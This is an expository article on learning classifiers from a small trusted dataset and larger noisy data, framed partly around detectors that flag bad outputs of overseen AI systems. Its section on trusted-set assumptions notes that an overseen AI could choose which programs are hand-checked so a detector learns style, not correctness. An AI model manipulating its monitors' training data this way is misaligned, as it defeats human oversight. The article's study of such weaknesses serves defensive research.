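# Training classifiers from small trusted labelled sets and larger untrusted data

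## The two datasets and what it means to trust one of them

A classifier is a computer program that sorts cases into categories, such as payments into "fraud" or "honest". Engineers usually build one by supervised learning, in which an algorithm adjusts the program until its answers match the labels on a set of examples. Reliable labels are often scarce. In cyber security, as Nodet, Lemaire and colleagues point out in *Biquality Learning* (2023), an expert has to do complex forensic work to label a case, so most of the data get their labels from hand-written rules that fit the task imperfectly. Engineers then have a small trusted set, whose labels people take to be correct, and a larger set of untrusted data, whose labels may be wrong, biased, tampered with or missing.

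Machine learning researchers have long studied how to train a good classifier from a small trusted dataset and a larger untrusted one, and the question now also arises in the oversight of AI systems. People who supervise an AI system want a detector, a classifier that flags the system's bad outputs or actions. They need it most for outputs that nobody was able to check, but they can label only the outputs that somebody could check.

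### The running example

In one example, each code submission consists of a task description and a program written for that task. People have checked 1,000 short submissions by hand and recorded whether each program really works. Another 100,000 submissions are longer, and for these we know only whether the program passed its tests. The goal is to train a classifier to predict whether the program in a submission, usually a long one, really works.

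*Importance Reweighting for Biquality Learning* (Nodet, Lemaire and colleagues, 2020) describes such pairs of datasets by two numbers. The first is the trusted share, p = |D_T| / (|D_T| + |D_U|), where D_T is the trusted set and D_U the untrusted data. In the running example, p is 1,000 out of 101,000, or about 1%. The second, q, runs from 0 to 1 and measures how useful the untrusted data are for learning the true relation between cases and labels. At q = 1 every label is good and the task is ordinary supervised learning. At q = 0 the untrusted labels carry no information, so the task is semi-supervised learning, with a few labelled examples and many unlabelled ones. At p = 0 there is no trusted set, and the learner has only noisy labels. In the running example, q lies between 0 and 1 because a test result is informative but faulty.

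How often code that passes its tests is still wrong depends on the code and on the tests. In *Precise Debugging Benchmark* (2026), 216 repaired programs for short contest-style problems passed the available tests but differed from the reference solution, and the contest site's own judge rejected 4 of them, or 1.85%. The rate is much higher for patches to real software projects. Yu, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-ABS*, took 11,041 patches by AI coding agents that had passed the tests of SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 problems from open-source Python projects. Strengthened tests rejected 2,184 of them, or 19.78%. In one case the program had to give a database password to another program that accepts only text. The original test tried only a password that was already text, so 25 patches without the necessary conversion passed. Besides the difference in code length, the two kinds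 of tests have different purposes. Contest organisers design theirs to defeat wrong solutions, whereas a project's developers write theirs to confirm one particular fix.

Tests also reject correct code. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, an audit of the harder benchmark SWE-Bench Pro, estimates that about 30% of the benchmark's tasks are broken. Some have tests that check for details missing from the task description, and others have tests that cover so little that an incomplete fix passes. Both faults can occur in one test suite. *SWEPatchTest* (Lu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) examined a suite that an AI model had written for a bug in the web server Caddy. Judged against the benchmark's official tests, the suite rejected 66.2% of the incorrect patches and accepted only 49.1% of the correct ones.

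A test result is therefore a weak label, a stand-in for the real answer that is easy to obtain but error-prone. Suppose that 60,000 of the 100,000 long submissions pass their tests, that one in five of these is wrong (close to the rate Yu and colleagues found), and that no working program fails. The untrusted data then contain 12,000 fake positives, twelve times the number of examples in the trusted set. A fake positive is a case in which every measurement indicates success but the desired outcome did not occur.

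### Scores, thresholds, probes and fine-tuning

Most classifiers give each case a score, then use a threshold to turn that score into a yes or a no, as González, Moreo and Sebastiani (2023) describe in *Binary Quantification and Dataset Shift*. Here, a high score means "probably broken". Suppose that at some threshold a detector flags 9,000 of the 12,000 fake positives and 4,800 of the 48,000 working programs that passed. Its recall, the share of truly bad cases that it flags, is 75%, and its false alarm rate, the share of good cases that it flags, is 10%. Lowering the threshold can raise both rates but cannot reduce either.

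AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) summarizes performance without fixing a threshold. It is the probability that a randomly chosen bad case gets a higher suspicion score than a randomly chosen good one, with ties counting as half. A value of 0.5 is chance and 1 is a perfect ranking.

AUROC depends heavily on which cases are included. A detector that merely repeats the test result would have an AUROC of about 0.88 over all 100,000 long submissions, and would classify about 88% of them correctly, because the tests catch the 40,000 failures. Among the 60,000 that passed, it would give every program the same score, so its AUROC would be exactly 0.5 and its recall would be zero. *Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering* (Roger, Greenblatt and colleagues, 2023) therefore computes AUROC only over cases in which all the measurements indicate success.

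With 1,000 trusted examples, most engineers would build a code classifier from a pretrained model, a large neural network that has already learned to predict text or code. Fine-tuning trains the network further on the new examples, changing its weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour. A probe leaves the weights unchanged and fits a small classifier to the network's activations, the list of numbers a(x) that it computes internally while processing a submission x. This classifier is usually linear, with the score w·a(x) + b, so training has to find only the weights w and the constant b. A linear probe can pick up only what the activations already express linearly, while fine-tuning, as Roger and colleagues note, may create representations that the network did not have before.

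### How the two distributions can differ

Write X for the submission and Y for the label it carries. P_T(X,Y) is the joint distribution behind the trusted set: it gives the probability of drawing a particular submission together with a particular label. P_U(X,Y) is the same for the untrusted data. Bayes' formula splits any joint distribution in two ways:

P(X,Y) = P(Y|X) P(X) = P(X|Y) P(Y).

In the first product, chance picks a submission and then a label for it. In the second, chance picks a label and then a submission that carries it. Nodet and colleagues name four kinds of shift after the factor that differs between the datasets:

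- Covariate shift, P_T(X) ≠ P_U(X): the hand-checked programs are short and the others are long.
- Concept drift, P_T(Y|X) ≠ P_U(Y|X): a program that crashes on empty input gets "broken" from a hand checker and "works" from tests that never try empty input.
- Class-conditional shift, P_T(X|Y) ≠ P_U(X|Y): the broken short programs mostly contain a wrong formula, and the broken long ones mostly mishandle a rare case.
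- Prior shift, P_T(Y) ≠ P_U(Y): 80% of the short programs carry the label "works", against 60% of the long ones.

González and colleagues list half a dozen other names for prior shift alone, including "label shift" and "target shift", and Moreno-Torres, Raeder and colleagues (2012), in *A unifying view on dataset shift in classification*, found authors who used "covariate shift" in contradictory senses. Moreno-Torres and colleagues therefore define each shift by what stays fixed as well as what changes. Covariate shift means that P(X) changes while P(Y|X) stays the same, and prior shift means that P(Y) changes while P(X|Y) stays the same. They confine covariate shift to problems in which the features determine the class, as a cardholder's behaviour determines whether there is fraud, and prior shift to problems in which the class produces the features, as a disease produces symptoms. In problems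 of the fraud type, concept drift means that P(Y|X) changes while P(X) stays the same.

The strict versions matter because correction methods rely on the fixed part. A method for pure covariate shift changes each example's weight but not its label, which is safe only if labels mean the same in both datasets. In the running example they do not, because the two datasets were labelled in different ways, and the programs differ too. Moreno-Torres and colleagues set such double shifts aside as currently impossible to solve. A trusted set improves the prospects because it gives the learner labelled examples from both distributions at training time. Nodet and colleagues base their case for tackling arbitrary shifts on this.

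If the task description settles what counts as working, then whether a program works is a fixed fact about the submission, and the true P(Y|X) is always 0 or 1. The textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) notes that the covariate-shift assumption holds automatically when labels are deterministic like this. The rule that determines the true labels is therefore the same for short and long programs, and any concept drift in the example comes from the labelling. But that rule can still be impossible to infer from short programs alone.

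### Four assumptions in the word "trusted"

Calling a dataset trusted can mean that its labels are correct, that its examples represent the target distribution (the population of cases the classifier will be used on), that they cover every kind of case that matters, or that no adversary chose them. A dataset can have any three of these properties without the fourth.

The 2020 definition by Nodet and colleagues explicitly requires only that the labels be correct, but even careful people do not always label correctly. The evaluation group METR tested this for code review in *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026). Active maintainers of three open-source projects judged 47 human-written patches that the projects had merged years before, without being told where the patches came from. They accepted about 68%. The rejected patches were not necessarily wrong, and the maintainers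 rated the average patch as 90% of the way to acceptance, which METR takes as a sign that the final decision is partly subjective. Whether a program works is a narrower question than whether to merge it, so hand checks of short programs are probably more reliable, but their error rate may still not be zero.

A trusted set is representative if it is a random sample of the target distribution. Hendrycks, Mazeika and colleagues (2018) make this assumption in *Using Trusted Data to Train Deep Networks on Labels Corrupted by Severe Noise*. Their experiments guarantee it, as do those of Nodet and colleagues, because both teams start with a fully labelled dataset, set aside a random part as trusted and corrupt labels in the rest. In practice, people label the examples they can easily get, which may not be representative. Moreno-Torres and colleagues give the example of social scientists who survey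 too many students and too few prisoners. Audits can have the same problem. OpenAI's *Why we no longer evaluate SWE-bench Verified* reports that tests rejected correct solutions in at least 59.4% of the problems audited, but the auditors had picked problems that models often failed, so the figure is weak evidence about the rest of the benchmark.

The harm selection does depends on what drives it. Moreno-Torres and colleagues add a variable s, equal to 1 when a case enters the training set. If s is independent of X and Y, there is no shift. If s depends only on X, for instance on length, covariate shift is likely. If s also depends on Y, any of the shifts can occur. Selection in the running example seems to depend on length, but if hand checkers set aside puzzling programs, it would also depend on the answer, Y, because subtle bugs make programs puzzling.

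Coverage requires less than representativeness. Suppose that 10% of the trusted programs handle dates, against 1% in the target distribution. The set is unrepresentative, but an engineer can correct for this by giving each example x the weight P_target(x) / P_T(x), which is one tenth for the date programs. If no trusted program handles dates, the denominator is zero and no weight helps. Moreno-Torres and colleagues use the term "censorship" for the extreme case, in which a fixed rule, such as "check nothing over 20 lines", gives some inputs no chance of selection. Random sampling doesn't ensure coverage either. If one submission in a thousand contains a certain kind of bug, a random sample of 1,000 has about a 37% chance (0.999^1000) of including none of them.

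The assumption about adversaries is the easiest to overlook. Hendrycks and colleagues count deliberate poisoning among the sources of bad labels in the untrusted data, but an adversary can also exploit the trusted set without falsifying anything. Someone who chooses which short programs are checked by hand could send working programs in one coding style and broken ones in another. Every label would be correct, but a classifier could still learn to judge style instead of correctness. When an AI system under oversight writes the programs, it might make this selection itself.

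### Which dataset resembles the target

Nodet and colleagues use the term biquality learning for learning from a trusted and an untrusted dataset that have the same features and the same set of labels but different joint distributions, P_T(X,Y) ≠ P_U(X,Y). In their setup, the trusted distribution is the distribution of interest, P_target = P_T. An engineer can therefore hold back, say, 200 of the trusted examples to get an unbiased estimate of how well the classifier will do in use. If the untrusted data turn out to be worthless, the engineer can discard them and still have a classifier for the right population, though perhaps a mediocre one.

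Much AI oversight reverses the arrangement. Roger and colleagues describe their trusted set as a "restricted easy part of the distribution", on which people can say with confidence what happened. In one of their datasets, it consists of functions of four lines or fewer. The untrusted data are wider and harder, and the detector is meant to be used on them, so P_target(X) is close to P_U(X), but the correct labels for those cases are missing. Correctly labelling a random sample of the untrusted data would solve the problem, but Roger and colleagues define these cases as ones that people do not understand, which rules that out.

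If the trusted set contains only short programs, held-back trusted examples measure only performance on short programs, which was not in doubt. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) makes the general point that where people cannot evaluate performance on the true task, they cannot directly measure whether training on an easier one has carried over. Methods that reweight the untrusted data to resemble the trusted set also target the wrong population, because the correct weight for every long program is then zero.

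The running example can fall on either side, depending on why the hand checkers stopped at short programs. If longer programs were too expensive to check, the solution is to spend the budget on fewer checks of randomly chosen submissions, including long ones. METR did something similar when it paid maintainers to review AI-written patches that had passed their tests. The maintainers would have merged roughly half, after an adjustment for their own inconsistency, though some of the refusals concerned style rather than function. If the checkers stopped because they could no longer tell whether a program worked, more money would not help. Yin, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025), in *Towards Scalable Oversight via Partitioned Human Supervision*, argue that this problem will be common with advanced systems, because even the best experts know only one narrow area. Experts may still be able to give a partial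 label. For example, a cardiologist may be able to say that a patient's illness is not a heart disease without being able to say what it is.

### Four views of the missing information

Researchers disagree about what could stand in for the correct labels on the long programs:

- A few trusted labels can correct many untrusted ones, because they show how the untrusted labels go wrong.
- Structure in the untrusted data supplies the missing labels, for instance where working and broken programs fall into separate groups.
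- A pretrained model already holds the answer, so the trusted labels need only help to find it.
- Trusted data cannot settle what a detector learns, because "this program works" and "this program passes its tests" may agree on every trusted example and come apart only on the rest.

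## The view that a few trusted labels can correct many untrusted ones

The main argument for using the trusted set to study errors in the untrusted labels is that it may take only a few hundred examples to learn how often a test suite is wrong, compared with perhaps tens of thousands to learn what makes a program work. Engineers who know the pattern of errors can allow for it in all 100,000 untrusted examples, so they need the trusted set only to estimate a few numbers.

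Consider a version of the running example in which the tests also reject some good code. Hand checkers have found 200 bad submissions and 800 good ones among the 1,000 short programs. The tests pass 80 of the bad ones (40%) and fail 40 of the good ones (5%). A transition matrix records these rates, with a row for each true label and a column for each test result:

| True label | Passes | Fails |
|---|---|---|
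| Good | 0.95 | 0.05 |
| Bad | 0.40 | 0.60 |

With 200 bad submissions, the estimate of 40% has a standard error of about 3.5 percentage points. The same 200 submissions would give a much poorer picture of all the ways a program can be wrong.

### Training through the matrix

Gold Loss Correction, which Hendrycks and colleagues proposed in 2018, estimates such a matrix and builds it into the training of a classifier. It has three steps:

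1. Train a network on the untrusted data, taking the labels as they are. For each submission x, the network outputs p̂(ỹ | x), its estimate of the probability of each untrusted label ỹ. Here, that is the chance that x passes or fails its tests.
2. Run this network on the trusted examples. For each true label i, average the outputs over the set A_i of trusted examples with that label. This gives the matrix entries: Ĉ_ij = (1/|A_i|) Σ p̂(ỹ = j | x), where the sum runs over the x in A_i.
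3. Train a second network to predict the true label. On trusted examples, compare its output with the true label directly. On untrusted examples, first multiply the output by the matrix, which turns a prediction about the true label into a prediction about the test result, and compare that with the actual result.

Suppose the second network in step 3 gives a submission a 70% chance of being bad. Under the matrix, the submission then has a 0.7 × 0.60 + 0.3 × 0.05 = 43.5% chance of failing the tests. If it passes, the usual penalty, minus the logarithm of the probability given to the actual outcome, is −ln(0.565) = 0.57. Without the correction, a pass would be treated as proof that the program is good, and the penalty would be −ln(0.3) = 1.20. Training through the matrix therefore gives a much smaller penalty for predicting that a passing program is probably bad.

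The correction can change the final verdict. If 43.5% of a group of similar submissions fail, ordinary training gives each an estimated 43.5% chance of being bad, which is below one half. Training through the matrix gives an estimate of (0.435 − 0.05) / 0.55 = 70%, where 0.55 is the difference between the two failure rates, 0.60 and 0.05.

Step 2 averages probabilities because the simpler method, counting the first network's most probable label for each trusted example, can distort the matrix. If the network gave every bad program a 60% chance of failing, "fails" would always be the most probable label, and the matrix would show a failure rate of 100%. Hendrycks and colleagues tested this simpler method, and it came second to theirs on average in most of their comparisons.

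Both later steps rest on assumptions. Step 2 assumes that, given the submission, the true label provides no further information about the untrusted label. Hendrycks and colleagues prove that this holds whenever the input determines the true label, as it does for code.

Step 3 needs the stronger assumption that every bad submission has the same 40% chance of passing, whatever its bug, but real tests don't work this way. If a test suite never tries empty input, every program whose only fault is a crash on empty input will pass. A network that can recognise such programs gets the lowest penalty by calling them good, because good programs have the highest pass rate in the matrix. The correction can handle test errors that look random to the network, but not errors that consistently affect a kind of bug it can recognise. The uncorrected trusted examples offer some protection if they include such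 bugs.

### What the experiments found, and what followed

Hendrycks and colleagues tested the method on three image datasets and three text datasets. They corrupted the labels at eleven strengths, from none to complete, and averaged the error over all eleven. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, the average error across their settings was 6.9% with Gold Loss Correction and 42.6% with no correction. Forward correction, an earlier method that estimates the matrix without trusted labels, averaged 23.0% error.

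The gains were largest when the corruption flipped each class to one particular other class. With 5% of the data trusted, the correction reduced the average error on CIFAR-10 from 53.3% to 6.6%. Labels flipped this way do great damage if a network learns them as correct, but they lose little information. If every label in a two-class problem is flipped, for example, a few trusted examples are enough to reveal the flip, and reversing it restores every label.

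These experiments suited the method because the researchers had generated the errors from a transition matrix. Another test, on CIFAR-10, was more like the running example. The untrusted labels came from a weak classifier, so the errors depended on the image, and only 40% of the labels were right. With 1% of the data trusted, about the share in the running example, the correction reduced the error from 28.3% to 26.9%. With 10% trusted, it reduced the error from 25.9% to 19.2%. The improvement at 1% was a tiny fraction of the improvement with artificial flips.

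The method also did well on the naturally occurring errors in Clothing1M, a set of a million clothing pictures from online marketplaces, with labels that a program took from the surrounding text. Hendrycks and colleagues used all 50,000 human-labelled training images as the trusted set and reached 80.67% accuracy, against 79.03% for forward correction. Estimating the matrix does not seem to have been the main difficulty. In one test on CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with 100 classes, replacing the estimated matrix with the true one reduced the average error by only 0.96 percentage points.

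Later methods used the trusted set to learn more about the errors. *TrustNet* (Ghiassi, Younesian and colleagues, 2020) requires both an untrusted label and a true label for every trusted example. One network predicts the class from the image, and a second learns to predict the true label from that prediction and the untrusted label. The two networks then produce a second label for each untrusted example, and the final classifier learns from a shifting mixture of both labels. The trusted set was 10% of the training data, and the method assumes that the errors follow the same pattern in both datasets.

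Li, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *Trustable Co-label Learning from Multiple Noisy Annotators*, extended the idea to several sources of labels, each with its own matrix. They used the trusted set to calibrate a network, adjusting its predicted probabilities to match how often it was right, and then combined its predictions with the sources' labels. In one experiment, calibration alone raised the network's accuracy from 30.1% to 43.3%.

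Combining sources in this way assumes that their errors are independent given the true label. The same assumption matters for labelling functions, the hand-written rules that some engineers use in place of annotators. Suppose that 20% of submissions are bad and that two test suites both have the matrix above. If their errors are independent, a submission that passes both has about a 4% chance of being bad. If the second suite merely repeats the first, the chance stays at about 10%, but the formula still gives 4%. Test suites by the same author may well share blind spots, so the true chance could be closer to 10%.

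### Reweighting the untrusted examples

A second family of methods leaves the labels alone and changes how much each example counts. Let L be the loss, the penalty for a wrong prediction, and suppose that the trusted distribution P_T is the one that matters. The goal is to minimise the average loss under P_T, but most of the examples come from P_U. Multiplying and dividing by P_U gives

E_T[L] = Σ P_T(x,y) L(x,y) = Σ P_U(x,y) · [P_T(x,y) / P_U(x,y)] · L(x,y) = E_U[βL],

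where β(x,y) = P_T(x,y) / P_U(x,y) and the sums run over all pairs of a case x and a label y. In words, the average loss on trusted data equals a weighted average loss on untrusted data, provided that each example has the weight β. An example counts for more if its combination of case and label is more common in the trusted distribution than in the untrusted one. The derivation needs P_U to be above zero wherever P_T is, since otherwise it divides by zero.

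Nobody knows β, so the methods have to estimate it. Nodet and colleagues proposed two ways of doing so in 2023. The first, IRBL2, extends their earlier method IRBL (Importance Reweighting for Biquality Learning) and splits β into two ratios:

β(x,y) = [P_T(y|x) / P_U(y|x)] × [P_T(x) / P_U(x)].

Two classifiers estimate the first ratio. One learns from the trusted set to predict the true label, and the other learns from the untrusted data to predict the untrusted label. For the group of similar submissions above, the first classifier would ideally give a 70% chance of "bad" and the second a 43.5% chance of "fails". An untrusted example from this group that failed then gets a weight of 0.70 / 0.435 = 1.61, and one that passed gets 0.30 / 0.565 = 0.53. After weighting, 70% of the group counts as bad.

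A third classifier estimates the second ratio by learning to distinguish trusted examples from untrusted ones without using the labels. Suppose it gives one of these submissions a 5% chance of being from the trusted set. Since there are 100 untrusted examples for every trusted one, such programs are (0.05 / 0.95) × 100 = 5.3 times as common in the trusted distribution. The two weights become 8.5 and 2.8. A final classifier then trains on both datasets, and each trusted example has a weight of 1.

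The method is somewhat circular. It works only if the first classifier can predict true labels well from the trusted set alone, but then there would be little need for the untrusted data.

K-PDR, short for K-Probabilistic Density Ratio, avoids the problem by splitting β the other way:

β(x,y) = [P_T(x|y) P_T(y)] / [P_U(x|y) P_U(y)].

It trains one classifier for each of the K labels, and each learns only to tell trusted examples with that label from untrusted ones. In the running example, one classifier separates the hand-checked good programs from the programs that passed, and the other separates the hand-checked bad programs from the programs that failed. An example's weight is the odds that it is trusted, according to the classifier for its label, multiplied by |D_U| / |D_T|. A program that passed but looks unlike the good programs in the trusted set therefore gets a low weight, and no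 classifier has to learn what makes a program good.

Nodet and colleagues compared these methods on 36 public datasets, which they damaged in two ways. In some experiments they swapped labels in whole regions of the data, affecting up to half of the untrusted examples. In others they removed most of the examples from the smaller clusters within each class. They scored the classifiers by Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance-level agreement with the true labels and 1 for perfect agreement.

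When trusted examples were scarcest, at a few thousandths of the data, the methods made almost no difference. With swapped labels, IRBL, IRBL2 and K-PDR all scored 0.457 on average, and pooling the two datasets without correction scored 0.459. When trusted examples were most plentiful, IRBL and IRBL2 reached 0.630, K-PDR 0.539 and pooling 0.486, but training on the trusted set alone gave 0.619. When clusters were missing, K-PDR did best, but it never beat pooling by more than 0.01.

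Nodet and colleagues call these results potentially "quite underwhelming". The third classifier in IRBL2 did not improve on the original IRBL. Their explanation is that a well-calibrated classifier already has low confidence on unfamiliar cases, which lowers the weights without a third classifier. They also note that their experiments thinned out some groups but never added untrusted cases from regions absent from the trusted data. Untrusted long programs paired with a trusted set of short ones would be a harder test.

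### Setting the weights during training

*Learning to Reweight Examples for Robust Deep Learning* (Ren, Zeng and colleagues, 2018) uses the trusted set to choose the weights during training, without explicitly estimating β. Methods for noisy labels usually favour examples with a low loss, because a high loss suggests a wrong label, whereas methods for rare classes favour examples with a high loss, because these are often the rare cases. If a dataset has both problems, the loss alone cannot show whether an example is mislabelled or merely unusual. Ren and colleagues argue that a small trusted set is needed to distinguish the two.

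Their method works on a small batch of untrusted examples at a time. For each example i, it computes the gradient g_i, the direction of change in the network's parameters that would increase that example's loss fastest. It also computes the average gradient g_T over the trusted examples. The example's weight is proportional to max(0, g_i · g_T), so an example gets a positive weight if learning from it would also reduce the loss on the trusted set, and a weight of zero if it would increase that loss. The method rescales the weights to add up to 1, updates the network and moves on to the next batch. Training takes about three times as long as usual.

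With 40% of the labels in CIFAR-10 replaced at random and 1,000 clean images as the trusted set, the method reached 86.9% accuracy, compared with 68.0% for ordinary training. But randomly weighting the examples gave 86.1% without any trusted labels, so nearly all of the gain in this experiment is weak evidence about the value of trusted labels. Ren and colleagues suggest that random weights stop the network from memorising errors.

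The evidence is better for a different kind of error, in which 40% of the labels were changed to one "background" class. Random weights reached 69.5% accuracy, and the method reached 86.7% with just ten trusted images per class. Ordinary training followed by fine-tuning on the same trusted images reached 82.8%, or 85.2% if the researchers stopped the first stage early. Using 15 trusted images in total lowered the method's accuracy by only about 2%, and using more than 100 brought no further improvement.

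Hendrycks and colleagues found the method much weaker than their own, Gold Loss Correction. Averaged over all strengths of corruption, its error on CIFAR-10 was 27.3%, against 6.9% for Gold Loss Correction. On CIFAR-100 its error was 70.0%, which was worse than making no correction. The label errors in this comparison again came from a transition matrix, which favours a method that estimates one.

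More recent theory explains why the weights can stop working. In *Revisiting Meta-Learning with Noisy Labels*, Zhang, Holtz and colleagues (2025) analysed very wide networks and found three phases of training. At first, the weights rise for examples whose labels agree with those of similar trusted examples and fall for the others. The weights of mislabelled examples then stay at zero while the network learns to fit the trusted set. Once it fits that set almost perfectly, the trusted gradient nearly vanishes, and mislabelled examples can regain some weight.

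Their proof assumes that the network treats two examples as similar when they belong to the same class and as dissimilar when they don't. Subtle bugs may violate this assumption, because a program with one wrong comparison may resemble a good program far more than it resembles other bad ones. In that case, its incorrect label "passes" matches the labels of the trusted programs most like it, and the method keeps it at full weight. Zhang and colleagues replaced the gradients with a direct measure of similarity to 2,000 clean examples. On CIFAR-100 with 40% of the labels shifted to a related class, their method reached 73.2% accuracy, compared with 61.7% for the best earlier method they tested. They note that researchers do not yet fully understand how a biased trusted set affects such methods.

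### Semi-verified learning

All of these methods assume something about how the untrusted labels go wrong. In *Learning from Untrusted Data*, Charikar, Steinhardt and Valiant (2016) studied what can be learned when most of the untrusted data may be arbitrary. In their semi-verified model, a fraction α of the n untrusted points comes from the distribution of interest, and an adversary may choose the rest. The learner is not told which points are which, but it also has k verified points from the distribution of interest.

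If α is one half or less, the untrusted data cannot be enough on their own. An adversary could add a shifted copy of the real data, and nothing in the data would show which version was real. A few verified points can identify the real one. According to Charikar and colleagues, if an algorithm can narrow the possibilities to m candidates, about log(m) verified points should be enough to choose between them.

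Their main theorem describes how far the untrusted data can narrow the search. Suppose a model has d adjustable numbers, and we know at the start only that their best setting lies in a ball of radius r. An algorithm can use the untrusted data alone to find a much smaller region, an ellipse, that contains a nearly optimal setting. The loss of that setting exceeds the best possible by at most a constant times S·r/√α, where S measures how much the genuine points vary around their average. The size of a region here means the sum of its squared half-widths, which is d·r² for the ball and at most a constant times r²/α for the ellipse. With d = 10,000 and α = 0.1, the ellipse is smaller by a factor of about 1,000, ignoring the constant.

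This works because bad points can move the answer only slightly if they resemble the genuine ones, and if they pull hard in one direction, they stand out as a group that the algorithm can remove. For some simple models, Charikar and colleagues show that a single verified point is then enough to find a good setting with high probability. Without the untrusted data, the error bound for one point would grow with √d and usually be useless.

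This is the strongest guarantee for combining trusted and untrusted data because it holds even against deliberate tampering, but it does not yet cover detectors. Charikar and colleagues apply their theorem to linear classification and find the bound "essentially vacuous", because a classifier that ignores its input and always answers 50% would satisfy it. The guarantees are more useful for tasks such as estimating an average, but *High-Accuracy List-Decodable Mean Estimation* (2025) notes that earlier algorithms for this could produce only rough candidates, so the semi-verified learner also had a large error.

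The model also relies on two assumptions that may not hold in the running example. The first is that the verified points come from the distribution of interest, but the hand-checked programs are all short. The second is that the genuine part of the untrusted data looks like a sample from that distribution. If we count a submission as genuine when its test result is right, the genuine submissions include hardly any bad programs with subtle bugs, because the tests usually pass those programs.

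### Estimating how many submissions are bad

Sometimes engineers want to know only how many bad cases a new batch contains. The transition matrix can answer this without any new trusted labels. If a share π of the batch is bad and the rates in the matrix still hold, the share that fails the tests is

f = 0.60π + 0.05(1 − π), so π = (f − 0.05) / 0.55.

If 27% of a new batch fails, then 40% of it is bad. In *Detecting and Correcting for Label Shift with Black Box Predictors*, Lipton, Wang and Smola (2018) generalise this to any number of classes, with any classifier in place of the tests. They measure the classifier's error rates on labelled data, record how often it gives each answer on the new data, and invert the matrix of error rates to recover the true share of each class. Epidemiologists had used a similar estimator as early as 1966 to work out how common a disease is from an imperfect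 screening test.

Lipton and colleagues also use the result to retrain the classifier. If the share of bad submissions has risen from 20% to 40%, each bad training example gets a weight of 0.40 / 0.20 = 2 and each good one a weight of 0.60 / 0.80 = 0.75. This reweighting improved predictions in their experiments, in which they changed only the class frequencies.

The estimate depends on three conditions:

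- The change must be a prior shift in the strict sense, so each class looks the same in the old and new data.
- Every class in the new data must also occur in the labelled data.
- The matrix must be invertible. With two classes, this means that the tests must fail bad programs at a different rate from good ones.

If the third condition only barely holds, a small error in the failure rate becomes a large error in the estimated share of bad programs. With the matrix above, an error of one percentage point in the failure rate becomes an error of 1.8 points in the estimate. If the tests passed 90% of bad programs and failed 5% of good ones, the divisor would be 0.05 instead of 0.55, and the same error would become 20 points.

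Suppose we apply the matrix from the short programs to a new batch of 100,000 long submissions, 20% of which are bad. Suppose also that the tests pass 80% of the bad ones, because long programs tend to fail only in rare cases, and still fail 5% of the good ones. The tests then fail 4,000 of the 20,000 bad programs and 4,000 of the 80,000 good ones, or 8% in total. From this, the formula gives (0.08 − 0.05) / 0.55, or about 5.5%, as the share of bad programs, when the true figure is 20%.

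The error is worse among the submissions people would be inclined to accept. The matrix implies that about 2,200 of the 92,000 passing programs are fake positives, but 16,000 are.

The first condition failed because bad long programs do not look like bad short programs, so the tests catch them at a different rate. The other two conditions still hold. Nothing in the result suggests a problem, since the matrix predicts exactly an 8% failure rate for a batch that is 5.5% bad. The formula would give an impossible, negative answer only if the tests failed bad programs less often than good ones.

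Gold Loss Correction would make the same mistake with individual predictions. If 70% of a group of similar long programs are bad but only 15.5% of the group fails the tests, training through the old matrix would give each program a 19% chance of being bad. The detector might still rank long programs correctly if the tests missed every kind of bug equally often, because groups with more bad programs would still fail more often. If the tests miss some kinds of bug more than others, the ranking will be wrong as well.

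### Where the two datasets do not overlap

Reweighting cannot fix this, because it only changes how much existing examples count. Hand checkers label the programs that crash only on empty input "bad", but the tests always pass them. Such a program paired with the label "bad" has positive probability under P_T and zero probability under P_U, so β is undefined for that pair. The weighted average E_U[βL] omits these cases whatever the weights, so the classifier can learn about them only from the few in the trusted set.

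The opposite gap occurs where the trusted set has no examples, as with long programs. Their correct weight is zero, but their estimated weights may not be. IRBL, for instance, still uses its first classifier to estimate the chance that a long program is bad. That classifier was trained only on short programs, so the weight depends on how it extrapolates, and there are no trusted labels for long programs to check the extrapolation against.

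## The view that structure in the untrusted data supplies the missing labels

The long programs in the running example have no trusted labels, but regularities in them may make up for this. If several imperfect checks usually agree about a program, their pattern of agreement gives information about how accurate each check is. If good and bad programs form separate groups, a few labels may be enough to identify which group is which. Even a list of confirmed bad programs can help, because subtracting their features from those of the whole collection leaves an estimate of what the good ones look like. Each idea has its own family of methods and relies on its own assumption, which cannot be fully checked using the untrusted data.

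### Labelling functions and label models

Programmatic weak supervision combines many sources of weak labels. Ratner, Bach and colleagues (2017), in *Snorkel*, describe a widely used system with three stages:

1. People write labelling functions, short programs that either label a case or abstain. For code submissions, one function might return the test result, and another might return "bad" for any program that ignores error messages.
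2. A label model estimates how accurate each function is from how often the functions agree, without using true labels. It then combines their answers into a probability that each submission is bad.
3. An end model, which is an ordinary classifier, trains on the submissions with these probabilities as labels. Its input is the whole submission, so it can also classify cases on which every labelling function abstains.

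The trusted set has only a supporting role. Users consult a few of its examples while they write the labelling functions and keep others for a final test. On four open-source datasets, Snorkel came within an average of 3.60% of the performance of models trained on large hand-labelled datasets. Estimating the functions' accuracies improved performance by 5.81% over weighting all functions equally. *Stronger Than You Think* (Zhang, Cai and colleagues, 2025) reports that on realistic tasks, training directly on trusted labels can take more than 1,000 of them to match weak supervision.

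### How agreement reveals accuracy

The triplet method, the label model in *Fast and Three-rious* (Fu, Chen and colleagues, 2020), shows how to estimate a rule's accuracy without true labels. Y is +1 for a bad submission and −1 for a good one, and v_i, the answer of rule i, is also +1 or −1. The rule's correlation with the truth is a_i = E[v_i Y], the average of the product. A rule that is right with probability p has a_i = 2p − 1, so a_i is 1 for a perfect rule and 0 for one that is right half the time.

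If the errors of two rules are independent given the truth, then

a_i a_j = E[v_i Y] · E[v_j Y] = E[v_i v_j Y²] = E[v_i v_j],

because Y² is always 1. The last expression contains no true label. It is the share of submissions on which the two rules agree minus the share on which they disagree, and anyone can measure it on the untrusted data. Three rules give three such equations with three unknowns, and the solution for the first rule is

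|a_1| = √(E[v_1 v_2] · E[v_1 v_3] / E[v_2 v_3]).

Suppose three rules have correlations of 0.8, 0.6 and 0.5 with the truth, so they are right on 90%, 80% and 75% of submissions. An engineer who does not know these figures can still measure the pairwise agreements, which are 0.48, 0.40 and 0.30. The formula gives √(0.48 × 0.40 / 0.30) = 0.8 for the first rule, and the corresponding formulas give 0.6 and 0.5 for the other two.

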